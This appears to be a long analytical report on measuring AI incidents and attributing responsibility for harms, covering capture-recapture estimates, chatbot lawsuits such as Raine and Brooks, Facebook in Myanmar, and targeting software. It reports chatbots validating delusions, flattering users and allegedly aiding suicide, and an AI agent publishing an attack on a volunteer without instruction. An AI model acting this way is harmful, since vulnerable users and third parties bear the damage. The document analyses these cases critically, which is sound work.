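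These numbers are too small to show a trend, and most such conversations never reach the news, so the researchers also estimated the totals from other sources. They assumed OpenAI's figure for ChatGPT, 0.15% of weekly users, applied to every chatbot in both years. They combined it with estimates of the number of American users, which rose from about 34 million a week in January 2024 to about 243 million in December 2025. They took the share of bad answers from OpenAI's evaluations, which they read as showing about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

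| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with a harmful answer | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harmful share | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

The share of conversations that were harmful fell by almost half, although the paper inverts the division, printing it as 3/1.7. Mengesha and colleagues classify the trend as "mitigating", their term for a harm that becomes rarer per use while exposure grows. With rough allowances for error, they give this classification a 59% probability. The number of harmful conversations still rose by about two-thirds, so the label alone could easily mislead a reader.

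On the same assumptions, harmful conversations would have peaked at roughly 600,000 in July 2025 and fallen to about 130,000 in December, a sharp drop that the annual totals do not show. The researchers acknowledge that their method cannot detect a rise and fall within a single period.

A more serious problem is that the harmful share comes from OpenAI's percentages of bad answers. The researchers multiplied exposure by those percentages to calculate harmful conversations, then divided the result by exposure, which gave the same percentages averaged over the year. The estimate therefore does not independently test whether chatbots became safer.

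OpenAI's percentages also describe answers in "challenging" conversations about suicide and self-harm. Models probably do better in easier ones, so the figures of 2.4 million and 4 million are likely too high. OpenAI's record may also be a poor guide to Character.AI's, whose chatbots tend to agree with users and are popular with teenagers. The study shows convincingly that a rise in database entries can be an artefact, but it cannot establish how much harm occurred.

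### Estimating the incidents that no list contains

Human rights researchers counting the dead in a war often have several lists of victims, all incomplete, and estimate the total from the overlap between them. Biologists developed this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals.

Suppose a church has a list of 200 people killed in a district, a human rights group has a list of 150, and 50 names are on both. The group found 50 of the church's 200, or a quarter. If it also found a quarter of all the dead, the total is:

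200 × 150 / 50 = 600

The two lists together name 300 people, so another 300 are on neither. Peru's Truth and Reconciliation Commission used a more elaborate version of this method in 2003 and estimated that about 69,000 people had died in the country's internal conflict, although its lists named fewer than 25,000. In 2019 the economist Silvio Rendon reanalysed the same data with different assumptions and estimated about 48,000 deaths.

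The method can also work on AI records. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, replayed recorded sessions of AI agents while repeatedly shutting down the programs that forward their logs. He estimated the total number of actions, including those missing from every log. His 95% intervals contained the true total in 269 of 277 valid runs. He excluded another 23 runs because of technical faults, and if those count as failures, the result no longer clearly meets his target of 90%. This was a controlled test, and real-world incidents are less likely to meet the method's assumptions.

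Each death is a distinct unit to count, but nobody has agreed where one AI incident ends and the next begins. An investigator could follow *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026), which treats each incident as one unit and records its size separately. This would work for a chatbot fault that affected a known number of people, but not for a scoring system that had made small mistakes every day for years.

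The estimate depends on matching records correctly. Researchers match the dead by name, date and place, but two databases may describe the same chatbot incident under different product names and dates, with the victim anonymous in both. If the researcher in the example had recognised only 25 of the 50 shared names, the estimate would have doubled to 1,200. In one of Theodoro's simulations, matching actions by their effects instead of by an exact identifier reduced the share of intervals that contained the true total from about 95% to 40%.

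Estimating the total number of incidents from the overlap between two lists requires the lists to be independent, but the AIID and the OECD monitor both rely mainly on news reports. Suppose there were 1,000 incidents, the press covered 200 of them, and each database picked up a random half of those 200. Each would have 100 incidents and they would share about 50, which gives an estimate of 100 × 100 / 50 = 200. The estimate would include only the incidents the press covered and miss the other 800.

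Adding a third news-based database would not help. Theodoro's estimates worked because he could compare the logs with a different kind of record, the state in which the agents had left their files and data. When he used only the two sets of logs, which failed at the same moments, his intervals contained the true total in 10 of the 277 runs. For AI incidents, that different record might be a regulator's complaints file or a hospital's notes.

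**Similar chances of being recorded.** A viral chatbot reply is far more likely to appear on any list than a wrong credit score is. Researchers can partly correct for this by making separate estimates for each type of harm, country or language, but they can't see every difference that affects whether an incident is recorded. In another of Theodoro's simulations, the logs were slightly more likely to lose actions that the other record also missed. Only 19% of the intervals contained the true total, but they were barely wider than before, so the results gave no sign of the error.

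The formula counts every entry as a real event. If a safety test, a composite story or a forged transcript appears in only one list, the overlap looks smaller and the estimate is too large. Researchers would have to remove such entries first, as Mengesha and colleagues did by hand.

Kumar and colleagues write that duplicate reports in their catalogue cannot show how many events nobody disclosed, because their sources overlap and are not random samples. The sources do not strictly need to be random samples, but they would have to meet the conditions above, and the existing incident databases do not meet them.

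The method is more likely to work for a narrow and serious category, such as suicides in one country after long conversations with a chatbot. Because each death has a name and a date, an investigator could compare coroners' files, a support group's records, and a list that combines lawsuits and news reports, since most such lawsuits make the news. Even then, the estimate would leave out any death where nobody had looked at the person's phone, because none of the lists could record it as a chatbot case.

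## Linking a harm to an AI system

An investigator has to work out whether an AI system was involved in a harm, which system and version it was, and whether its behaviour contributed to the harm. Good records can usually settle the first two questions. The third also requires judgement, because no record shows what would have happened if the system had behaved differently. For example, a chatbot conversation found on a dead person's phone does not by itself establish that the chatbot had anything to do with the death.

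### Whether AI was involved

If someone used a chatbot, their account history, payments or browser history will normally show it. It is harder to link a picture, a letter or an official decision to an AI system, because the investigator may have only the finished product.

Provenance marks, such as the signed information that some companies attach to AI-generated images, survive only if every program that handles the file keeps them. In October 2025, reporters at *The Washington Post* uploaded a marked AI-generated video to eight social media platforms. Only YouTube disclosed where it came from, in a description that viewers had to open. A missing mark is therefore poor evidence that a person made something. A mark can also be wrong. In September 2025, Nikon revoked the certificates used for its cameras' authenticity signatures after a photographer got a camera to sign an image it had not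 taken.

Software that detects AI-written text has improved a lot. In 2023, OpenAI withdrew its own detector, which had caught 26% of AI-written passages and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones. Jabarian and Imas, of the University of Chicago, tested four detectors in 2025. The best commercial product almost never missed AI-written passages or flagged human ones, while an open-source detector wrongly flagged at least 30% of human passages.

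When AI-written text is rare, even a good detector can be wrong about most of what it flags. For example, a detector might catch 90% of AI-written letters and wrongly flag 1% of the others. If AI wrote only 50 of a benefits agency's 10,000 refusal letters, that detector would flag about 45 letters correctly and about 100 wrongly.

A detector also tests only whether AI wrote the text, not whether it made the decision. An official may decide on a refusal herself and ask a chatbot to polish the letter, or a clerk may write the letter after a program has made the decision. The style of a letter is therefore poor evidence that the decision was automated.

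### Which system and version

People usually know which brand of chatbot they used but not which model. The brand alone is not enough to support a finding about the model, because one version may flatter or encourage users far more than the next, as OpenAI's withdrawn update of April 2025 did.

The model name shown on screen may not identify the model that produced an answer, and even a correct name may not explain the model's behaviour. In September 2025, OpenAI began switching some emotional or sensitive ChatGPT conversations to a different model, one message at a time, while the menu continued to show the model the user had chosen. The same month, Anthropic reported that a routing fault had sent some requests for its Claude Sonnet 4 model to wrongly configured servers, which made the answers worse even though the model was the one users had requested. In the worst hour, the fault affected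 16% of requests.

Asking a chatbot to identify itself is also unreliable. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024, the model often identified itself as ChatGPT.

Outsiders can sometimes test which model a service is running. In *Model Equality Testing* (2025), Gao, Liang and Guestrin sent the same prompts repeatedly to a service and to a reference copy of the model it claimed to use, then checked whether the two sets of answers differed by more than chance. They tested 31 services offering Meta's open-weight Llama models, and 11 differed from the version Meta had published. The test does not show why they differed; a provider may have compressed the model to save money, changed a setting or substituted another model.

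This works because anyone can download Llama. Nobody outside OpenAI or Google has a reference copy of their closed models, so an investigator can only compare today's answers with answers saved earlier. An organisation that put the same few hundred prompts to the main chatbots every week would at least have a dated record of when each one changed.

Without such a record, people tend to identify the version by its release date. In November 2026, the family of a 13-year-old girl sued Google over conversations she had with Gemini on a school laptop. EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026), a page by her lawyers, links the start of her heavy use in December 2025 to a model released that month. The lawyers allege that Google knew this model was its most dangerous yet. Bot Mutiny's *Parents Sue Google Over Gemini on School Chromebook* (2026) names a model released that month, Gemini 3 Flash.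 The dates match, but she kept using the service until March, and a search product may run several models. The family can establish what Gemini wrote to her without knowing the version, but they would probably need Google's logs to show that the new model was to blame.

### Causes and contributions

A system's behaviour is a but-for cause of a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. If a caseworker would have stopped a woman's benefits without the system's fraud score, the score was not a but-for cause. Contribution is a weaker standard, which the behaviour meets if it was one of the factors that together produced the harm, or if it made the harm more likely, earlier or worse, even if the other factors might have been enough on their own.

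The but-for test gives an odd result when each of several causes is enough to produce the harm on its own. Suppose two agencies' programs both wrongly flag the same woman, and either flag alone would stop her payments. Her payments would have stopped without the first flag, and also without the second, so under the test neither program caused the harm.

Lawyers and epidemiologists also separate general from specific causation. General causation means that an exposure can produce a kind of harm, and specific causation means that it did so in a particular person. In October 2026, the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had designed a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). Doctors already know that stopping anti-seizure drugs can kill, so the harder question is specific causation.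 Pharmacy records, leftover tablets and blood tests could help show whether she followed the schedule. When someone dies by suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot, both kinds of causation are in dispute.

### From a relative risk to one person

Epidemiologists have a formula for getting from groups to individuals. Let RR, the relative risk, be how many times likelier a harm is among exposed people than among similar people who were not exposed. Then:

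probability of causation = (RR − 1) / RR

Suppose 10 in every 1,000 people develop a disorder without the exposure and 30 in every 1,000 do with it. The relative risk is 3. Of the 30 exposed people who develop the disorder, 20 would have stayed well without the exposure, so the probability that it caused any one person's disorder is 20/30, or 67%. This probability passes 50% only when the exposure more than doubles the risk, which is why some American courts have looked for a relative risk above 2.

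The formula is reliable for a single person only if several assumptions hold. The two groups must be alike apart from the exposure. If heavy chatbot users were already lonelier, and loneliness alone doubled their risk, an observed RR of 3 would reflect a true effect of only 1.5, and the probability would fall to 33%. The estimate must be reasonably precise, because an RR between 1.2 and 7 gives a probability between 17% and 86%. The person must also resemble the people in the study. A result for healthy adults may not apply to a teenager with a history of depression, who might be more sensitive to what a chatbot writes or might have come to harm anyway.

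The formula also assumes that the exposure never prevents the harm. Suppose 10 in every 100,000 people would die by suicide without chatbots, and that chatbots prevent four of these deaths but cause four others. The total is still 10, so RR is 1 and the formula gives a probability of zero, although chatbots caused four of the ten deaths. The formula can also give zero if an exposure only brings forward deaths that would have happened later in the study.

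### Research on psychological harm

The main studies of chatbots and mental health don't estimate a relative risk for suicide or psychosis. In a four-week trial in 2025, researchers at MIT and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT by text or voice for different kinds of conversation. Those who spent more time with it were, on average, lonelier and more dependent on it at the end. But the researchers didn't randomise the amount of use, and every group used a chatbot, so the trial cannot show whether heavy use made people lonely or lonely people used it more.

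Danish psychiatrists searched the health records of nearly 54,000 patients and reported in 2026 that 38 had notes suggesting harm from chatbot use, including worsened delusions. The search may have missed cases in which clinicians didn't learn about the chatbot use or didn't write it down. Some of the 38 may have turned to a chatbot because they were already becoming psychotic, in which case the chatbot may not have caused the harm.

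*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), a Stanford-led study, gives the closest view of such conversations. It analysed more than 390,000 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who said chatbots had harmed them. The chatbots presented themselves as sentient in about a fifth of their messages. It is plausible that such messages contribute to breakdowns, but without similar logs from unharmed people, nobody can tell whether they are more common before a breakdown.

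Press coverage sometimes overstates what the research supports. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing*, covers a paper in *JMIR Mental Health* that draws on existing research. According to the headline, chatbots "appear to be causing" serious psychological harm, but the article describes severe outcomes "linked to" extensive use and mentions possible benefits, such as short-term relief from loneliness.

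Many people would talk to a chatbot shortly before dying by suicide by coincidence alone. In September 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, estimated that 1,500 people a week might be talking to ChatGPT and then dying by suicide. He started from about 15,000 suicides a week worldwide and assumed that a tenth of those people used ChatGPT, the same share as in the world population. This calculation would give the same figure if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. It would be more useful to compare the chatbot histories of people who died by suicide with those of people of the same age and psychiatric history who did not.

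### Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that the chatbot had advised him on how to do it (Arshad, 2025, *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*).

The complaint, as quoted by Tech Policy Press, gives figures from OpenAI's monitoring. Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. OpenAI's software flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence.

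The figure of 1,275 has limited value as evidence, because a message urging someone to call a suicide hotline also mentions suicide. Free Press Journal's *Here's What A Teen Spoke To ChatGPT* reports that *The Washington Post* analysed the account data and counted 74 warnings against suicide. OpenAI says ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Both counts may be right if the *Post* and OpenAI counted differently. The flags are better evidence, since they show that OpenAI's software could detect the danger while the conversations continued.

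The family's lawyer told PolitiFact that ChatGPT was the last thing Adam talked to, that it had given him instructions and offered to write a suicide note, and that on the final night "it pushed him along". The lawyer is inferring ChatGPT's influence from timing and content. Timing is weak evidence, as Altman's estimate illustrates. The content is much stronger evidence if the quotations are fair, because encouragement and practical help could change what a person does.

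OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In its court filing, it cites Adam's statements to the chatbot that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025). He also wrote that people he trusted had ignored his cries for help (Claims Journal, 2025). OpenAI further argues that, if the harm can be attributed to any cause, Adam's misuse of the product "caused or contributed to" it (quoted in Futurism).

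A history of suicidal thoughts bears on whether he would have died anyway, but it doesn't rule out that ChatGPT contributed to his death. Most people with such thoughts do not die by suicide, and encouragement may affect vulnerable people most. ChatGPT's referrals to help may have reduced the risk, but they also show that it continued the conversation after it had detected a crisis.

Linking the harm to ChatGPT depends heavily on messages the public has not seen. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) objects that the complaint used "selective portions" of the chats, and says the company gave the court the transcripts under seal. By 17 December 2025, the family had chosen to keep only some of them sealed. With the complete log, an investigator could check who first raised each idea, whether Adam's plans became more specific after particular answers, and whether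 he acted on those answers. This would be far better evidence than word counts, though it would not prove what he would have done without ChatGPT.

Even if ChatGPT caused the death, a single case cannot establish that the industry's priorities made it inevitable. Some of the family's allies have drawn that broader conclusion. In a statement published by the Tech Justice Law Project (2025), Camille Carlton of the Center for Humane Technology called the death "the inevitable outcome" of an industry focused on market dominance.

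### Stein-Erik Soelberg and Allan Brooks

In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. The Decoder reports that he had been confiding in ChatGPT, which interpreted receipts as coded messages and convinced him that his mother was at the centre of a conspiracy. The federal lawsuit alleges that the chatbot "validated his belief" that she was spying on him, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. If he already held the belief, ChatGPT may have strengthened it but did not create it.

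The chats that were public in December 2025 were not enough to establish whether the chatbot contributed to the deaths. The Associated Press reported that they contained no specific discussion of him killing his mother or himself, and his mother's estate said that OpenAI had refused to hand over the full history. OpenAI called the deaths heartbreaking and said it would review the lawsuit.

The two deaths have led to two lawsuits that raise different causal questions. The Daily Journal (2026) reports that the mother's estate is suing in state court over whether ChatGPT contributed to her killing, while his estate is suing in federal court over whether it contributed to his suicide. OpenAI argued that the cases were too similar to proceed at the same time. In April 2026, a federal judge disagreed, doubting that the state case would resolve everything in the federal one. A jury could reasonably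 answer the two questions differently, for instance by finding that ChatGPT fed his fear of his mother but that he killed himself because of what he had done to her.

Allan Brooks, a Canadian, survived his breakdown, so there is more evidence about it. Over several weeks in May 2025, ChatGPT persuaded him that he had made world-changing discoveries. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) analysed the transcript of more than a million words with Brooks's permission and found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages. Brooks reportedly had no history of mental illness, and the delusion collapsed after he described his discovery to Google's Gemini, which told him it was almost certainly false. Doctors investigating a drug's side effects similarly check whether symptoms stop when the patient stops taking it. Brooks might have recovered at that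 point anyway, but the case that ChatGPT caused the harm is stronger than in either death.

### Where the cases stand

The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) coordinated the Raine and Brooks suits with others against OpenAI. *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reported that there were about two dozen by July and that lawyers expected 50 or more. In August the judge was still appointing the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (MLex, 2026), and the litigation could last for years. Eight state attorneys general filed their own suits in October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes these suits as mainly accusing the company of making unfounded safety claims. A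 state could win on that ground without proving that ChatGPT caused anyone's death.

Settlements also leave causation undecided. In January 2026, Google and Character Technologies agreed to settle suits over harms to young users, including two suicides, according to Law360's *E.S. et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*. But courts can make findings about the psychological effects of software. In March, verdicts in New Mexico and California held social media companies liable for harm to minors, as Bloomberg Law's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026) reports.

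### Facebook and the Rohingya

Before any of these lawsuits, human rights organisations had concluded that an algorithm helped cause harm. In August 2017, Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, and more than 700,000 fled to Bangladesh. In *The Social Atrocity* (2022), Amnesty International concluded that the algorithms of Facebook's owner, Meta, had "substantially contributed" to these atrocities by promoting hatred of the Rohingya.

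Amnesty relied partly on internal documents leaked by Frances Haugen, a former employee. In a 2016 study, Facebook's researchers concluded that the company's own recommendation tools accounted for 64% of the times people joined extremist groups. According to a 2019 document, features such as recommendations and optimising for engagement were a significant reason why hate speech flourished. Another document, from 2020, covered a video of U Wirathu, a monk known for inciting hatred of Muslims. More than 70% of the video's views came from people who had been watching something else when Facebook suggested it.

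Amnesty also interviewed Rohingya refugees, activists and former Meta staff. The refugees described the hatred they had seen on Facebook before the violence, and activists had repeatedly warned the company. From all this, Amnesty inferred that Facebook's ranking had spread anti-Rohingya posts further than they would otherwise have gone, and that those posts had helped prepare people for violence.

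The first part of the inference is fairly strong, because the documents show how the system generally behaved and Facebook's own staff wrote them. But none of them contains measurements of what the ranking did in Myanmar in 2017, and a refugee who saw a hateful post could not know whether an algorithm had promoted it or a neighbour had shared it. The link between the posts and the killings is weaker still, because the army planned and carried out the campaign and had persecuted the Rohingya for decades.

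In 2018, Meta acknowledged that it had not done enough to stop people using Facebook to "incite offline violence", but that admission did not cover its algorithms. In response to Amnesty's report, Meta said it supported efforts to hold the army accountable and had given data to UN investigators, but it did not address the finding about its algorithms.

In 2024, the UN's investigative mechanism for Myanmar identified 43 Facebook pages in a covert network tied to the army and more than 10,000 posts containing hate speech. This strengthens the evidence against the army but does not show how far Facebook's ranking spread the posts. In a 2025 experiment published in *Science*, Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension, which required no help from X, to reorder the feeds of 1,256 X users in the United States. Over ten days, seeing more or fewer hostile political posts shifted people's feelings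 towards the opposing party by about two points on a 100-point scale. The experiment supports general causation, in that ranking can change attitudes, but such a small change in feeling does not show that ranking can lead people to take part in an atrocity.

### Contribution as the threshold

Human rights investigators who had to prove but-for causation could seldom blame anything except the most direct actor. Amnesty would have had to show that the atrocities would not have happened, or would have been smaller, without Facebook's algorithms. The more determined the army was, the more easily Meta could reply that the attacks would have happened anyway. A chatbot company could likewise argue more easily that a user would have come to harm anyway if that user was already very vulnerable. A contribution threshold avoids this problem and suits reports meant to change a dangerous product or prompt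 a fuller investigation. The UN Guiding Principles also distinguish causing a harm from contributing to one, though who is responsible for a contribution is a separate question.

Critics can reply that almost anything contributes to a harm. Adam Raine's internet provider carried his messages, and a manufacturer made the device he typed on. If those count as contributions, readers learn very little from a finding that ChatGPT contributed. Adding "substantially", as Amnesty did, helps only if the investigator explains how large a contribution has to be. OECD guidance for companies excludes "minor or trivial" contributions but leaves the threshold to judgement.

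The objection is right about contribution in the loosest sense, but investigators can apply a stricter standard without returning to the but-for test. They can name the specific behaviour, show that it reached the people concerned, explain how it could have led to the harm, and identify a realistic alternative that would probably have reduced the risk. The internet provider does not meet this standard, because it only carried messages it could not read. For ChatGPT, the alternative is a system that stops helping and brings in a person when its own software detects a crisis.

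If the complete transcripts support the complaint, the Raine case meets this test, even though nobody can say whether Adam would otherwise have lived. The Rohingya finding only partly meets it. Amnesty named the behaviour, a mechanism and an alternative (a feed that does not reward engagement), but had little direct evidence of what Facebook's ranking had shown people in Myanmar before the attacks. Its evidence supports the conclusion that the algorithms probably contributed, but does not show how much.

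## Assigning responsibility to developers, deployers, users and states

Proving that an AI system contributed to a harm does not establish who is responsible for it, because several companies and a public agency may each have shaped what the system did. These actors do not all have the same duties, and human rights organisations apply different rules to states and companies.

### What states answer for

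The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, published the standard rules on state responsibility in 2001. A state is responsible for conduct that breaches its obligations and is attributable to it. The official conduct of its organs, such as a benefits office, is always attributable to it, even when an official exceeds her authority or ignores instructions. A private contractor's conduct is attributable to the state if the law empowers the contractor to exercise public authority, for instance by deciding benefit claims, or if the state directs or controls that conduct. Merely selling software to a government does not make a company's conduct attributable to the state. A responsible state must end the violation and make full reparation.

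Intent usually doesn't matter. If a benefits agency discriminates because its software does, the state has discriminated, whether or not any official knew.

States must also protect people from companies and other private parties. In 1988 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held Honduras responsible for the disappearance of a student, Manfredo Velásquez Rodríguez. It explained that a state can be responsible for a private person's abuse if it did not take reasonable care to prevent or respond to it. Investigators need evidence of what the state knew and what it could have done, such as complaints that a regulator left unanswered. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child applies a similar rule to companies that infringe children's rights, according to a passage quoted in Amnesty International's briefing on generative AI, *Violations in the Shell* (2026, also published as *Unlawful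 by design*).

In Britain, the law may fall short of the state's duty to protect. *AI, Protest and Surveillance* (2026), by Amnesty in Salisbury & South Wiltshire, summarises the views of Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which points out that existing laws apply to AI mainly when it is deployed. This leaves responsibility with those who use a system instead of those who design it. Regulators also have no power to test a system before its release or to block it. After this warning, the government could hardly say that it was unaware of these gaps, although they do not prove that Britain has breached its duty.

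### Causing, contributing and being directly linked

The UN Guiding Principles distinguish three ways a company can be involved in a harm. The table draws on the principles and later guidance from OHCHR and the OECD.

| The company's position | Test | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| It causes the harm | Its own acts or omissions bring the harm about | Stop, and remedy the harm |
| It contributes to the harm | It brings the harm about together with others, or enables or encourages someone else to do so | Stop its own part, use its influence to reduce what remains, and help to remedy the harm |
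| It is directly linked to the harm | It does not contribute, but a business relationship connects the harm to its operations, products or services | Use its influence over whoever is responsible, try to increase that influence, and consider ending the relationship if this fails |

To decide whether a company contributed to a harm, investigators look at how much it made the harm easier, whether it could have foreseen the harm, and what it did to prevent it. As in causal attribution, a company's place in the chain of causes is not enough to show that it contributed.

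A company's responsibility can also change over time. In a 2017 letter about banks, OHCHR advised that a company directly linked to a harm may come to contribute to it if the company knows about the harm and keeps failing to take reasonable steps. The date a company first received a warning can therefore be important evidence.

Amnesty International states the last duty in the table more strictly than the principles do. It says that a company whose influence is too weak must responsibly disengage, while under the official commentary the company should consider disengaging and weigh the harm that doing so might cause. The principles are not binding, so a finding that a company contributed to a harm does not make it liable in court. A judge would apply national rules on matters such as negligence, defective products or discrimination.

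### One benefits decision and four parties

In a hypothetical case, a developer sells access to a general-purpose language model. A vendor adapts the model to read claimants' files and rate their risk of fraud, and a welfare agency buys the adapted system. The system flags a woman who has done nothing wrong. A caseworker sees a red banner with no explanation and stops her payments. An investigator has already established that the flag led to the decision.

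The state is responsible because the caseworker is its official. The vendor probably contributed to the harm, since it built a tool for picking out suspects and gave the caseworker no way to check the result. The developer is directly linked to the harm through its customer. A single record could change this assessment.

| Party | Position so far | Record that would change it | New position |
|---|---|---|---|
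| Developer | Directly linked | Support tickets showing that its engineers helped tune the model to score claimants, despite known errors | Contributes |
| Developer | Directly linked | Logs showing that the vendor had switched to another company's model before the flag | Not involved |
| Vendor | Contributes | A contract and a system log showing that its software stopped payments automatically, under rules the vendor had set | Causes |
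| Vendor | Contributes | A written warning to ignore scores below 0.9, and a log showing that the agency later lowered the threshold to 0.6 | Perhaps only directly linked |
| Agency | Makes the state responsible for the decision | An instruction to the vendor to raise the scores of people born abroad | Makes the state responsible for the vendor's discriminatory design too |
| Caseworker | Acts for the state | A log showing that she opened bank statements clearing the woman and stopped the payments anyway | Personally at fault, with the state still responsible |

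The warning would count in the vendor's favor only if the vendor acted on it. If the vendor's own usage data showed the lower threshold and it kept supplying the software for a year, it would again be contributing to the harm. The caseworker's log also needs context. If managers allowed two minutes per file and reprimanded staff who overruled the software, much of the blame for her mistake belongs to the managers.

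One party's responsibility doesn't lessen another's, so proving that the vendor contributed doesn't reduce what the state owes the woman. But nearly every record in the table belongs to one of the parties, so an investigator may be able to prove the state's responsibility but have to leave the companies' responsibility undetermined.

Private users of chatbots fall outside the Guiding Principles, which apply to businesses. A man who uses Grok to make a fake nude from a colleague's photograph is responsible for doing so, and in many countries he commits a crime. X may also have contributed to the harm, because it supplied the tool and could foresee this use. Developers often point to usage policies in which users promise to behave responsibly. Amnesty International objects that policies nobody can enforce shift the burden from the company to the user. A policy does have some value if the company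 can show how often it detected breaches and how it responded.

### The problem of many hands

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson named the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for it. In 1996 Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, applied the idea to software, which large teams build partly from other people's components.

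In the benefits case, the developer did not know about the welfare agency, the vendor relied on the developer's tests, the agency relied on the vendor's, and the caseworker trusted the agency. Each excuse may be true. Sometimes the investigator only lacks evidence, and the right email would identify the person who ignored the risk. In other cases, even a complete record would show only small, understandable failures, none of which seems to deserve blame in proportion to the harm.

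Human rights rules avoid much of the difficulty of identifying a guilty individual by holding states and companies responsible as institutions. The woman can show that the state wrongly took her money without identifying the engineer at fault. The drawback is that taxpayers or shareholders pay, while the people who made the decisions may do the same again elsewhere. Thompson thought that blaming the institution let individuals off too easily, and argued that officials should answer for their own contributions even when others shared in the result. A report can address both institutional and individual responsibility by naming the responsible institution and describing what its managers knew.

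### Whether autonomous agents leave a responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that AI raises a harder problem, in which no amount of evidence would identify a responsible person. Andreas Matthias made the argument in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). It runs roughly as follows:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they could control and foresee what the system did to produce it.
2. For some things a learning system does, nobody meets this condition, because its developers train its behaviour instead of writing it and its users do not supervise each step.
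3. So for some harms, no person is responsible.
4. The system cannot be responsible either, because it is not the kind of thing that can deserve blame or punishment.
5. So for some harms, nobody is responsible.

AI agents make the second premise more plausible, because a user may give one instruction and see only the result of several hundred steps. The agent that published an attack on a volunteer at matplotlib did so without being told to, according to its owner.

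But the first premise is too strict. A man who lets an aggressive dog loose in a playground is responsible when it bites, even though he could not have known which child it would bite. He controlled whether to release the dog, and the kind of harm was foreseeable. Someone who gives an agent access to a company's only copy of its records is in much the same position.

Judging what people could have foreseen also depends partly on evidence. Incident collections are good evidence that a type of failure was already public knowledge, though they are a poor measure of how often agents fail. After several published cases of agents deleting files, a developer can't plausibly call the next one unforeseeable. The developer's own test results may show that it knew about the problem before those cases were published.

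These replies leave a smaller gap. Even when the developer and deployer are both careful, a system could still contribute to a new kind of harm that nobody had reason to expect. The law can make one of them pay compensation without fault, as it does with some dangerous products, but this doesn't establish that anyone is to blame. John Danaher argued in 2016 that people who want to punish someone for a robot's actions may find no suitable target and settle on a scapegoat. In 2022, Peter Königs doubted that such gaps would be a serious problem even if they existed.

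The gap matters little for most human rights findings, because a state can be responsible even if no individual is to blame. It matters much more in criminal law, where a prosecutor usually has to show what a particular person was thinking.

### Targeting software in Gaza and Iran

*Mind the Gap* (2015), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, applied this concern to fully autonomous weapons. A commander can be guilty for failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates, but a machine has no intentions and so cannot commit the underlying crime. The systems reported in Gaza and Iran are different, because they recommend targets and people approve them. To judge an approval, an investigator needs to know what the software showed the person who gave it.

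Physical evidence is unlikely to reveal whether an AI system contributed to a strike. At Minab, satellite images and the shape of a missile's fins helped show who had attacked. But a bombed school looks the same in satellite images whether it was hit because of a program's recommendation or because an analyst misread a map.

The best public evidence about Israel's targeting software is testimony from insiders. In April 2024 the magazine *+972* reported the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers, who described a system called Lavender that had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, and sources said the system was known to be wrong in about 10% of cases. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. The officers' accounts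 support one another, but readers cannot tell how independent they are, and no outsider has published the system's logs.

Human Rights Watch assessed Lavender and three other digital tools in a question-and-answer document in September 2024. It used press reports, official statements, and data that the Israeli military had posted online, which appeared to come from a system for monitoring evacuations. It concluded that the tools relied on faulty data and inexact approximations, and that using them risked violating the laws of war. This finding concerns the tools' unsuitability and does not trace any particular family's death to a score.

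Amnesty International's briefing goes a little beyond its evidence. It introduces the subject as "potentially unlawful usage" of generative AI, then refers to the "devastating use of AI for target acquisition" in Gaza, citing *+972* and *The Guardian*. Lavender is also an odd example for a briefing about generative AI, because it reportedly rates people using surveillance data and does not generate text or pictures.

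The briefing again relies on press coverage for the war on Iran, including a *Washington Post* report of 4 March 2026 that Anthropic's model Claude was central to the American campaign. On 5 May, Amnesty International wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic about the military use of their products. OpenAI answered on 12 May, but Anthropic had not answered when Amnesty published OpenAI's reply. Human Rights Watch had already asked Congress to examine any part AI played in choosing targets, since outsiders could establish little about it themselves.

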